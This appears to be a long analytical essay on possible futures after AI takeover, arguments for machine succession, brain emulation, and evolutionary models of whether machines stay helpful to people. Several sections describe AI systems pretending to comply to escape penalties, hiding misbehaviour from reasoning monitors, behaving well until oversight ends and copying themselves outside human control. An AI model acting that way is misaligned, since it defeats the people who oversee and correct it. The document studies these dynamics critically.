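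Survival could take very different forms. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take machines fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and that storing people as uploads would take even fewer, perhaps a trillionth of all resources. A machine with only the slightest concern for people might choose the option that used the least.

Greenblatt does not count people as dead if they agree to become uploads, but that choice would produce a robots-alone future, since uploads are not biological humans. The chance of a robots-alone future after a takeover could therefore be higher than his estimate of extinction. His estimate also covers only deaths within 300 years, and a colony in a shelter could die out later.

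People left on a habitable Earth would be better off, but they would not have a shared society unless they could influence the rules they lived under. Under Matolcsi's proposed bargain, people would have at least a billion years of freedom, and the machine would intervene only to prevent rival AIs and other dangers to human survival. This comes closest to a shared society, although people could not enforce it. Their best protection might be that machines have a reason to keep their present goals from changing, which is another of the convergent tendencies that make a takeover plausible. A machine that began with some concern for people would therefore try to preserve that concern.

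## Choosing machine successors, and merging with machines

People could voluntarily hand power to machines, and some writers defend such a succession. Others hope that people can keep up with machines by turning themselves into machines, a part at a time or all at once. Either route could leave no biological humans, even if no machine ever tried to harm people.

### Moravec's pension plan

In his 1999 book *Robot*, Hans Moravec calls intelligent machines the "children of our minds" because he expects them to grow out of human work, learn human skills and share human goals. He also wants their human parents to have a comfortable retirement. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) argues that if robots do all the farming and manufacturing while people earn a living by entertaining one another, money will flow to the robot industries and never come back, because robots buy no entertainment. In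 the extreme case, warehouses fill up with food that nobody can afford. He proposes that governments tax robot companies and pay out the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth.

Only humans would vote, so only humans would set the tax. Moravec would also build the law into the companies' motives, perhaps all of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions. Companies designed this way would not want to cheat, though he expects some creative interpretations of the law and a period of tuning. In a 1995 Wired interview, excerpted by Elon University, he admitted that a malfunction could always produce a rogue corporation. Law-abiding companies would then have to suppress it, by force if necessary.

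Anyone who went beyond broad human limits, for example by becoming a machine, would give up the vote, the pension and the right to live on Earth in return for a payment large enough to set up a homestead in space. This is an unusually detailed design for a human Earth surrounded by machines.

The later book makes the retirement sound less secure. According to *Robots* (1999), a review of the book in The Futurist, people own the robot companies in name only and may end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve.

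Moravec himself describes a weakness in the plan. He expects companies to build ever more accurate models of human psychology and to steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who are supposed to control the companies. The built-in laws would have to prevent this steering, so the plan depends on solving alignment first.

Space adds a further difficulty, because companies that lose their links with Earth would redesign themselves without human voters. Moravec expects their built-in laws to matter less and less. He also expects space to develop faster than Earth. Suppose the economy in space starts at a thousandth of the size of Earth's and doubles every year, while Earth's doubles every ten years. The space economy would overtake Earth's in about 11 years and be a thousand times larger after another 11. A planetary defence run by Earth's companies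 would then be outmatched.

Moravec hopes the machines would stay decent because beings with very long lives and memories need good reputations. That might make them honest with one another, but it protects people only if other machines care how a machine treats people. He also thinks the machines' basic principles will evolve by natural selection, so children who started with their parents' goals might not keep them for long.

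Moravec also pushed back his predictions. In 1993 he expected general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, and robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040. Later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

### Sutton on inevitability

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains machines by rewarding them, thinks nobody can prevent succession. He gave the podcaster Patel an argument in four steps. First, humanity has no government or organisation that can act for all of it, and no consensus about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they will go on to build superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

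The lack of a world government supports Sutton's conclusion less than it seems to, because countries that agreed on little else still phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The last step of his argument is plausible between species, but it shows at most that machines would hold most of the power, and people might survive with little. His conclusion also covers "augmented humans", some of whom could still be biological, so even if he is right, the outcome need not be robots alone.

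Sutton also encourages people to welcome the change. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers can understand and improve what they make. He counts the arrival of designed beings as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He thinks that people can choose whether to see the machines as their offspring, and that humanity's record is too poor to justify much fear of change. Patel replied that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them, so kinship does not settle whether someone deserves power.

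Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his main argument, because people cannot refuse something inevitable. He also called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future should follow one's own wishes. That criticism would apply equally to a laboratory that builds humanity's replacement without asking.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that replacing humanity with machines would be a good deed. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds with every trait that matters morally, including consciousness and a capacity for joy, and to leave out traits such as cruelty and prejudice. He adds the principle that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist.

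Most people already think it wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain, even though climate policy also changes who will be born. Shiller finds no good reason to accept a duty not to harm the future but deny any reason to benefit it. He concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction, because the land, energy and materials that support human lives could support better artificial ones.

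He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. He doesn't say anyone must give up having children. He would even accept a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity, though these communities would amount to a reserve unless the people in them had real influence.

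Shiller answers several objections. One is that struggle and imperfection make life worth living. He replies that designers could give machines the most valuable kinds, which are unlikely to be exactly the ones evolution gave people. Another is that medicine might perfect humans instead. He replies that human bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space.

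John Danaher makes a gentler case in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that creating artificial offspring could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after the people now alive have died. That is a reason to create them, but not a reason for humanity to die out, since children can normally flourish while their parents are alive.

### Whether the exchange would be worth it

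All this assumes that the successors would have experiences. Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, asks what would make a machine a "worthy successor", meaning one so capable and morally valuable that people should prefer that it decide the future. A machine that was merely powerful would not qualify. But nobody has a reliable test for moral value in machines, as the title of his conversation with the philosopher Susan Schneider, *Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not*, suggests. Faggella presents the conversation as part of a series on worthy successors.

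Shiller suggests that if machines behave as people do because of similar mental processes, they probably have similar experiences. Humanlike behavior would be good evidence of experience in a machine built like a brain, but it is much weaker evidence in today's language models, which have learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Shiller accepts that it is reasonable to doubt whether anyone could ever know if a machine has experiences.

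The doubt matters because the loss would be permanent. Let q be the chance that the successors are conscious, and let w be the value of their lives, if they are, compared with the human lives that the same resources could support. A simple calculation of expected value favours replacement when

q × w > 1.

If w is 10, a chance of consciousness just above 10 per cent is enough under this calculation, which means accepting a risk of almost 90 per cent that nobody would be left to experience anything. Waiting for better evidence would sacrifice very little by comparison. A delay of a thousand years would make only about one part in five million of reachable space unreachable, based on the previous section's figure for the expansion of the universe.

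Replacing people would also free very few resources if machines can leave the Earth, because nearly all of the Sun's light misses the planet and the machines could use that. Shiller's case is strongest if the machines must share the planet with people. Someone who wanted as much happiness as possible would still want the Earth too, because it could support a great many machines. But most people think that something valuable that already exists has some claim to continue, even if a better substitute is available.

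Shiller compares attachment to humanity with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. But racism harms people who already exist, whereas wanting humanity to continue takes nothing from machines that nobody has built. The comparison would be stronger if conscious machines existed and people denied them what they needed.

It is also unclear who could make the decision. A single community that kept having large families could undo everyone else's choice to die out, so voluntary extinction needs near-unanimous agreement over many generations. Without that agreement, anyone determined to end humanity would have to use force. A company that releases powerful successors may make the choice for everyone without a vote.

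### Kulveit on why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why people adopt these views, whether or not they are true. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he starts with the discomfort of people who build AI while knowing the arguments that it could end in disaster. They want to think of themselves as good and to be on the winning side of history. They are used to progress making life better, and they find it painful to imagine becoming obsolete. An ideology in which replacement by AI is noble or inevitable relieves this discomfort.

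He thinks people can build such an ideology from existing ideas. One is contempt for humanity, as when Faggella dismissed a future of "dumb apes forever". Others are the belief that machines are our children and the idea that campaigns against racism should extend to "speciesism". Chatbots may help too, because a persona that claims to be conscious can persuade people to protect and spread it.

One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that careful reasoning about consciousness and value plays a large part in many people's views. A similar psychological story could explain away belief in AI catastrophe, since believers may enjoy feeling they know an important secret. Another thought Kulveit had used scientific language to make an old complaint, that an idea spreads because it suits one's enemies.

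Kulveit replied that philosophy can supply profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he has in mind. Shiller published his argument in the journal *Bioethics*, so it needs an answer whatever his motives were. Kulveit offers some answers in an appendix. The best is that humanity could become much wiser and could still decide on a handover then.

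His psychological account may still be partly right. He expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AGI development. A survey could test this by comparing AI developers with similar engineers in other fields. If the two groups held the same views, his explanation would look much weaker.

### Implants in a few dozen people

Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015. A year later Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants that he has presented as a way for people to keep up with AI.

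Few people have a brain-computer interface so far. Neuralink said that 12 people had received its implant by September 2025, and in January 2026 it reported 21 participants in its trials. Synchron, whose device reaches the brain through a blood vessel, had implanted it in ten people by 2025. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 84 million neurons in a human brain. In the first patient, most of the electrode threads slipped out of place within weeks, but better software recovered much of the lost performance.

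In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that an implant had enabled a man with motor neurone disease to speak through a computer, with up to 97 per cent of words correct. He managed about 32 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. These devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and none has yet been shown to make a healthy person think faster.

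### From a fly's brain to a human one

Whole brain emulation, the technology that would produce uploads, requires a map of the brain's neurons and their connections, a good model of how the cells behave, and enough computing power to run the emulation.

Brain maps have grown quickly. Researchers charted the 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in 2025, with about 166,000 neurons. The same year, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, roughly one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

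From the worm to the adult fly, the largest complete brain map doubled in size about every 4.3 years. Reaching a human brain would take another 19 doublings, which at that rate would last until early in the next century. This is only a rough guide, because it rests on two data points and AI is already speeding up the tracing of neurons. If AGI comes much sooner, machines may do most of the work of emulating people, and emulation would give people no head start.

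Emulating a brain takes more than a map of its wiring. Scientists have had a wiring map of the worm's nervous system for four decades and still cannot reproduce all of the animal's behaviour. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's brain using one simple rule for every neuron. They correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding and grooming, but their simulated fly could not learn.

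Moravec proposed a less abrupt route in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. If a surgeon replaced each neuron with an artificial one that behaved exactly the same way, the patient would talk and act as before. He took this to show that consciousness does not depend on biology. But the patient would say that nothing had changed even if experience were fading, because the artificial neurons would produce the same words. The thought experiment makes machine consciousness more plausible, but carrying out the procedure would not prove that the patient was still conscious.

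### Hanson's world of copies

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes what might happen if emulated people, or "ems", arrived before any other kind of AGI. Once one good worker exists in software, an employer can make as many copies as it has computers to run, so competition drives the ems' wages down to about the cost of running them. Most ems live in a few hot, dense cities and work in virtual reality. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, and many are short-lived copies made for a single task.

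Ems soon outnumber biological people, who retire on their investments. Hanson suggests that the economy might double every month. If the number of ems grew at the same rate, a thousand of them would overtake eight billion humans in 23 months. The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but a typical em would experience it as one or two thousand years. If a parliament took nine months to pass a law, the wait would feel like 750 years to such ems.

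The economist Bryan Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He also argued that employers would copy the most docile people available, so the ems would be unusually robot-like humans. Hanson rejected both criticisms. The growth rate is very uncertain, since ems would still need people or robots to build their computers and power stations. But Caplan's point about selection applies even if growth is slow, because employers would still choose whom to copy, and the resulting population might have little in common with the people it came from.

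The retirement of biological humans also looks fragile. Hanson's scenario covers perhaps two calendar years, so most people alive at the start would live to see what came next. They would have to trust a society whose members had experienced what felt like centuries of change in laws and customs while the retired humans were still getting used to the first reforms.

### Whether merged people could keep pace

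A person with an implant can work only as fast as the slowest necessary part of the combination. Let h be the share of the original working time that must still pass through the biological brain, and let a machine do the rest s times as fast. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s).

If the machine is a thousand times as fast as the brain and the brain keeps a tenth of the work, the merged person works about ten times as fast as before. A machine with no human part works a thousand times as fast. To reach half that speed, the person would have to cut the brain's share to about a thousandth. With so small a share, the brain would be approving decisions it had little time to understand.

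Moravec (1997), in *The Senses Have no Future*, regards human senses and instincts as a growing liability. He points out that someone with artificial eyes and an artificial visual cortex would do better to take in information directly than to view it on a screen. The same reasoning would apply to every other part of a person that slowed the machine down.

An em has no biological brain to slow it down, so it could be as fast as other machines. It would probably cost more to run, because it has to simulate a brain that evolved to operate a body, while a machine designed for the job can leave most of that out. Ems could edit themselves to save money, but the more they removed, the less they would preserve of the people they were copied from. Merging could therefore help people keep some influence for a time, especially if the law also limited machines with no human part, but it would not let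 people win an open competition with those machines for long.

### Whether emulated people are robots

Ems are uploads, so a world inhabited only by them is a robots-alone future. It could still be much less bleak than a world of machines that feel nothing, because an accurate copy of a human brain is more likely to have human experiences than a machine trained only to behave well.

Gradual replacement makes the boundary between humans and machines harder to draw. One workable rule is to count people as biological humans as long as living brain tissue does part of their thinking. If people replaced their neurons one at a time, a whole population could cross that boundary without noticing any deaths. Nobody would have decided on extinction, because each person would have consented to only one operation at a time.

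This route is easier to defend than Shiller's because each person can consent to becoming a machine without making the choice for anyone else. But consent means little if those who refuse cannot earn a living. Moravec would protect those who refuse by sending the converts into space, but this rule would be hard to enforce once the converts were more powerful than the police. The pensions he proposes might do more to keep biological humans in existence, if governments began paying them while most voters were still biological.

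## Mutual dependence as a basis for living together

Pensions protect people only while someone can make the machines' owners, or the machines themselves, keep paying. In 1863, Butler conjectured that machines would treat people kindly because they would need them. This safeguard would require no enforcement, but whether need leads to kindness depends partly on which kinds of machine become common.

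### Natural selection among AI systems

Natural selection happens wherever things vary, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer copies depending on those traits. AI systems fit this description fairly well. Developers train many versions, copy what worked in the successful ones and withdraw models that nobody uses. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this process would favour selfish machines. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Selfish machines can spread this way even if nobody sets out to design them, and a careful developer cannot prevent it alone, because less careful competitors will win the customers.

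Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks people with such fears mistake machines for animals. A living thing must constantly rebuild itself or die, so evolution has given it drives to survive, grow and reproduce. A language model produces answers for people and takes its goals from their prompts, so he concludes that it has no motive to dominate anyone.

That is a good reason not to attribute animal instincts to a chatbot, but selection does not require motives. Wheat has none, yet it covers an enormous area of farmland because people plant it, which also shows that selection can favour usefulness to people. Hendrycks's law-breaking agent wins only if courts and customers fail to punish it, so the outcome depends on how people respond to what machines do.

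### Who gets repaired after a failure

Lo and Zhao (2026) test Butler's conjecture mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They study competing lineages, each a group of AI systems with the same inherited policy, such as one company's model family. Each lineage consists of many instances, where an instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts between three months and a year, so a human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

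They call an instance "aligned" when it spends some of its resources on a service to people, and "self-directed" when it spends them all on making more copies. This differs from the usual meaning of alignment because it covers only what a machine does, not its goals. "Helpful" is a plainer word for "aligned" in this sense.

The model shows a gap in Butler's argument. Machines could depend completely on people and still gain no advantage from kindness. If one lineage of machines helps to keep people healthy, and healthy people keep the power stations running, the electricity reaches every lineage, including those that did nothing for people's health. The helpful lineage uses resources to provide a benefit that its competitors share without contributing, so it grows more slowly than they do and becomes rarer. Helpful behaviour spreads only if people favour the particular machines that help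 them.

Breakdowns give people a chance to do this. The instances of a lineage share software and infrastructure, so one fault, power shortage or ordered shutdown can stop them all, and people then decide which to restore. The model uses these quantities:

- p is the chance of a shared failure in any one AI generation.
- c is the cost of helping, as a fraction of an instance's resources.
- s is the chance that people restore a helpful instance. They restore a self-directed one with chance 1 − s, so s is 1 if they judge perfectly and 0.5 if they cannot tell the two apart.
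- r = 2s − 1 is the gap between those two chances.
- hA/hH is the machines' capacity to restore themselves divided by people's capacity to restore them.

Suppose first that people judge perfectly and machines cannot repair themselves. If a fraction f of a lineage's instances are helpful, only those can come back after a failure. In normal times, helping slows the lineage's growth by a factor of 1 − cf. Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one that maximises

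p × ln f + (1 − p) × ln(1 − cf).

The answer is f = p ÷ c. A lineage that never helped would grow fastest until the first failure and then disappear. Helping is like buying insurance, which is worth more when accidents are common and less when cover is expensive.

If people make mistakes and machines can do some of their own repairs, selection favours a smaller helpful share:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r,

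held between 0 and 1. The second term represents self-directed instances that people restore by mistake, and the third represents machines that restore themselves. In both cases an instance survives the failure without having paid for the insurance.

If p = 0.02, c = 0.05 and s = 0.9, then r = 0.8. When machines have no capacity for self-repair, the favoured share is 0.40 − 0.12, or about 0.28. It falls to about 0.16 when they have 10 per cent of people's capacity, and to zero when they have about 23 per cent. Selection can therefore stop favouring help long before machines are self-sufficient. Even with perfect judgement, the share would reach zero when machines had about 41 per cent of people's capacity. Poor judgement can also reduce the share to zero, which happens when s is below about 0.78, even if machines cannot repair themselves at all.

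Better engineering also weakens the incentive. Halving the failure rate to 1 per cent would cut the favoured share from 28 to about 8 per cent, because insurance is worth less when accidents are rarer. In principle, people could replace accidents with planned shutdowns, which count as shared failures in the model. If shutdowns raised the total failure rate to one AI generation in 20, and inspectors were still right 90 per cent of the time, the favoured share would be 88 per cent. But hospitals and power grids that relied on the lineage would have to manage without it during each shutdown.

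These figures assume that each instance acts independently, so a lineage can contain a mixture of behaviours. Lo and Zhao also consider a lineage whose instances all act together, in which case selection favours either constant help or none. With the same p and c and no self-repair, it favours no help if people judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, but constant help if they judge correctly 93 per cent of the time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated in their hundreds, so some future systems may behave more like the second version.

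### Rewards in normal times

People can also reward helpful machines while everything is working, by giving them more computing power, data or money. Let B be the reward as a fraction of what an instance normally earns. Selection favours full helpfulness if people restore helpful instances more often than others and

rB ≥ c.

In the example, a reward of 6.25 per cent is enough to cover the 5 per cent cost of helping. If people judged correctly only 60 per cent of the time, the reward would have to be 25 per cent, because more of it would go to instances that had not earned it. This condition is similar to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals help relatives when the benefit multiplied by the degree of relatedness exceeds the cost.

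Rewards are a more promising basis for coexistence than repair, because they work even if failures are very rare. They are also close to what customers already do when they pay more for a system that serves them well. Contracts with machines might make these rewards more dependable. But B is the reward as a fraction of everything an instance earns. If machines' earnings grew tenfold, mostly from trade with other machines, and people's payments stayed the same, a 10 per cent reward would shrink to about 1 per cent and no longer cover the cost of helping.

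### How machines stop needing repairers

A lineage can also use resources to repair itself. If people's capacity for repair is one unit, helping in the worked example brings 0.8 units of extra repair for 5 per cent of an instance's resources, a rate of 16 to 1. Once self-repair gives a better rate than this, the share of resources that selection favours spending on helping drops straight to zero. Self-repair technology could improve steadily for years before then with no effect on behaviour, so a good record of helpfulness would give little warning of the change.

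A growing machine population can have the same effect without any new technology. If the same repair crews must serve twice as many instances, each instance gets half as much human repair, and hA/hH doubles. Starting from a ratio of 0.1, the favoured share would reach zero when the machine population was about 2.3 times as large. This applies to work such as replacing damaged hardware, but not to software patches, because every copy can use the same patch. If the machine population cannot keep growing without people, failures eventually shrink it and helpfulness can return.

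The time left before this happens depends mainly on how long mines, chip plants and repair work still need people. Companies could track part of the change by recording how much of the recovery from every large outage required human work.

### When some help is too little

Even where selection favours some help, people may not survive. Lo and Zhao describe the growth of the human population, in simplified notation, as

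g + E × [f × b − (1 − f) × d].

Here g is the growth rate without AI, b is the benefit from helpful activity and d is the damage from self-directed activity. E, people's exposure to AI, rises as machines become more numerous relative to people. If E can rise without limit, what happens in brackets eventually matters more than g, and human numbers keep growing only if

f > d ÷ (b + d).

If benefit and damage are equally strong, half of machine activity must be helpful, so the 28 per cent in the example is too little. If the benefit is four times as strong as the damage, only 20 per cent must be helpful. The example then meets the requirement if machines cannot repair themselves, but not if they have a tenth of people's repair capacity. In the second case, machines would still do 16 per cent of what people want them to do, but people would die out, provided the machine population could outgrow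 theirs without human repair.

Complete dependence offers people some protection. If machines cannot repair themselves, a shrinking human population repairs fewer of them, so machine numbers also fall and people can recover. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the two populations rise and collapse in turn. Butler was therefore partly right, although people recover here because the machines harming them collapse. The mathematics rules out a decline towards zero, but it treats population as a continuous quantity that can recover from any level, whereas a real community of a few hundred survivors could die out in one bad winter.

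If machines can partly repair themselves, chance can decide the outcome. In another simulation, a larger human population can do more repairs, which makes helping more worthwhile, and that help lets people multiply. Machines multiply at the same time. In one run, five shared failures during the first human generation slowed the machines, and people flourished. Another run with the same starting point had only one early failure, and people declined towards extinction. The helpful share passed the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs.

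That percentage is not a forecast, because Lo and Zhao chose the parameters and did not calibrate them to data. Nobody has a record of the kind of failure that p describes. To see how much their choices matter, they drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming no self-repair and no rewards. The favoured share was high enough in only 2.4 per cent of them. A reward of 20 per cent raised this to 36 per cent, and easing the assumptions about failures, costs, judgement and the required share together raised it to 99.7 per cent. These results show which quantities matter but provide almost no information about the actual odds.

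The population equation is also the least developed part of the model. It assumes that self-directed machines harm people, instead of deriving the harm from, for example, competition for land. It also assumes that human numbers would grow without AI, which today's low birth rates make doubtful.

### People who stop rewarding good behaviour

Finding out which machines are helpful takes effort. Lo and Zhao imagine two kinds of people: some make the effort to judge machines carefully, and others restore them at random. If helpful machines benefit both kinds equally, the careful people have fewer descendants because only they spend this effort. Careful judgement gradually disappears, and machines then have no reason to help anyone.

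Careful judgement can survive if those who practise it get some extra benefit, but only if enough people do it. Suppose careful people are right 90 per cent of the time and everyone else is right half the time. With the earlier values of p and c and no self-repair, selection favours never helping unless more than about 69 per cent of people are careful. Below that level, a careful person spends effort on judgements that have no effect.

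This is hard to believe as a prediction about people. It treats careful judgement as an inherited trait that spreads or dies out over generations, but a parliament can tax everyone and hire inspectors within a year. The same process works much faster among companies, however. A firm that pays for thorough testing has higher costs than a rival that relies on other firms' tests, so it may go out of business first. This is a good argument for paying inspectors from taxes or compulsory fees instead of leaving inspection to individual customers.

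### Penalties and pretence

While people still decide which systems to deploy, they can limit how many copies a badly behaved system makes, as well as withhold repairs. Lo and Zhao compare how four types of machine would fare under such a limit. One is self-directed, one complies, one pretends to comply, and one copies itself outside human control. In their example, complying reduces growth by 10 per cent, pretending by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Inspectors misjudge one instance in ten. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of what a self-directed machine would achieve with no penalty.

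| Copies lost as a penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance is the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Machines still gain by acting selfishly if the penalty is weaker, and they do best by pretending to comply if it is stronger. This is because inspectors sometimes punish compliant machines by mistake, while successful pretenders avoid punishment.

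The inspectors' mistakes set the upper limit. If they misjudged one in 20 instances instead of one in ten, compliance would win even under a total ban on copying for machines that failed inspection. If pretending were less burdensome than complying, however, no penalty would make compliance win. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues as a real case of pretence. When researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, strong pressure led the models to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

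Inspectors also need skills that do not depend on the machines they are judging. Lo and Zhao treat these skills as another kind of insurance, worth having only if AI fails often enough. In their example, keeping the skills leaves people 30 per cent worse off in normal times. If AI fails in one AI generation in 100, enough people keep the skills for penalties to work as long as a human generation contains at least 13 AI generations. If it fails in one in 500, the minimum is 64, which means a new AI generation about every five months. Very reliable machines would therefore gradually weaken the control meant to keep them helpful. Regular weeks of work without AI would counteract this for inspectors, courts and ministries.

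### After control ends

Helpfulness that depends on penalties may not last once people can no longer impose them. If people then restored machines at random and gave no rewards, helpful lineages would be held back by helping and get nothing in return. Suppose helping left a fully helpful lineage with 5 per cent fewer descendants than a selfish one in each AI generation, and there were 50 AI generations in a human generation. The ratio of helpful to selfish machines would then fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value in 25 to 30 years. Even a helpful lineage that started out 1,000 times as common as the selfish one would be outnumbered within three human generations.

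The decline can also be so slow that people could live beside helpful machines for a lifetime and reasonably but wrongly conclude that the arrangement was stable. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which people continued to favour helpful machines when making repairs, but gave no other reward. On average, at least 87 per cent of machine activity was still helpful during the first human generation after control ended, a period spanning 50 AI generations. The long-run levels were only 48, 38 and 20 per cent, and under the study's assumptions humans could not survive at the lowest level. Approaching these levels typically took between 12 and 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,350 years.

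These calculations leave out machines that understand what is happening to them. A system that foresaw the end of control might behave well until then and change immediately afterward. It might also try to influence the people who write the rules. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they do not model such strategies. They also do not model the companies that now decide which systems to copy. As long as companies make that decision, a change in liability law or public opinion could alter the direction of selection within a single AI generation.

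### Chakraborty's governed mutualism

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) also starts from mutual need but focuses more on institutions. People supply AI with energy, data, maintenance and legal permission, and get prediction, coordination and physical help in return. Ecologists have found that mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, can turn into exploitation when conditions change. Chakraborty therefore argues that the exchange between people and AI needs governance to stay balanced, including monitoring, rights of appeal and ways to reverse an AI's decisions.

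The simulation tracks human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. A coexistence index close to 1 means the first three are high and conflict is under control. With moderate governance, the index reaches 0.991. Without governance, it falls to 0.320, conflict is about six times as high, and AI gains a large advantage over people. With too much governance, AI does not dominate, but the index is only 0.352 because the rules suppress AI's development. The heavily governed society also takes 85 units of time to recover from a shock to its governance, whereas the moderately governed one recovers from every shock tested in less than eight.

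Chakraborty also ran the model from 1,225 starting points. About 52 per cent led to coexistence, 41 per cent to domination by AI, and 7 per cent to a state in which neither side gained much. How developed AI was at the start mattered more than how strong governance was. This suggests that rules work better if they are in place before AI becomes powerful. However, the percentages describe a grid of starting points that Chakraborty chose and are not probabilities.

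Part of the result follows from how Chakraborty set up the model. The index counts governance as a good in itself, so removing governance lowers the score even before anyone suffers. It also counts AI development as a good, so a society that deliberately kept its machines weak would score badly even if its people were content. In the full equations, society always moves towards a higher value of a single score, which rewards safety and mutual benefit and subtracts conflict. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that Lo and Zhao examine, in which a machine gains by making that score worse. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of the model's internal consistency, not measurements of real societies, and says researchers would still have to work out how to measure its variables.

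A middle course works best in both models, but for different reasons, so the two models support different policies. In Lo and Zhao's model, harsh penalties fail because inspectors make mistakes and pretending becomes worthwhile, so a government could keep the penalties and improve the inspections. In Chakraborty's model, heavy governance fails because it holds back useful AI. Better inspections would not solve that problem, so the government would have to relax some of its rules or accept less capable machines.

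## What forecasts and surveys say about the odds

The percentages in these models depend on values that the modellers chose. Surveys and forecasting panels collect people's expectations about the real world, but none of the best-known ones includes a question comparing a robots-alone future with a shared society. The closest question combines human extinction with permanent disempowerment, so a world of comfortable but powerless people counts the same as a world with no humans. Other surveys cover when human-level AI will arrive, or whether machines will have experiences.

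### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

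The survey asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. In the 2023 survey, which AI Impacts published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,321 researchers answered the same question. Their mean answer was 16.2 per cent and their median was 5 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

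The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five researchers answered 0, 2, 5, 10 and 64 per cent, the median would be 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. If the last researcher answered 100 instead, the mean would rise to 23.4 per cent but the median would not change. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean is more useful to someone who cannot tell which researcher is right and wants to give every view equal weight.

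The median doubled between the two surveys, but the mean rose by only about two points. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when few of them have changed their minds. When AI Impacts pooled the latest answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. If a few more in every hundred had answered 5, the pooled median would have been below 10.

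Most of these researchers worry more about other harms than about extinction. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. The two findings are compatible, since someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still worry more about deepfakes.

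### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compares the predictions of experts and the public with those of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on questions about the near future. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* quotes only a figure near 3 per cent, which leaves out the disagreement. These numbers are lower than AI Impacts' partly because they cover only extinction.

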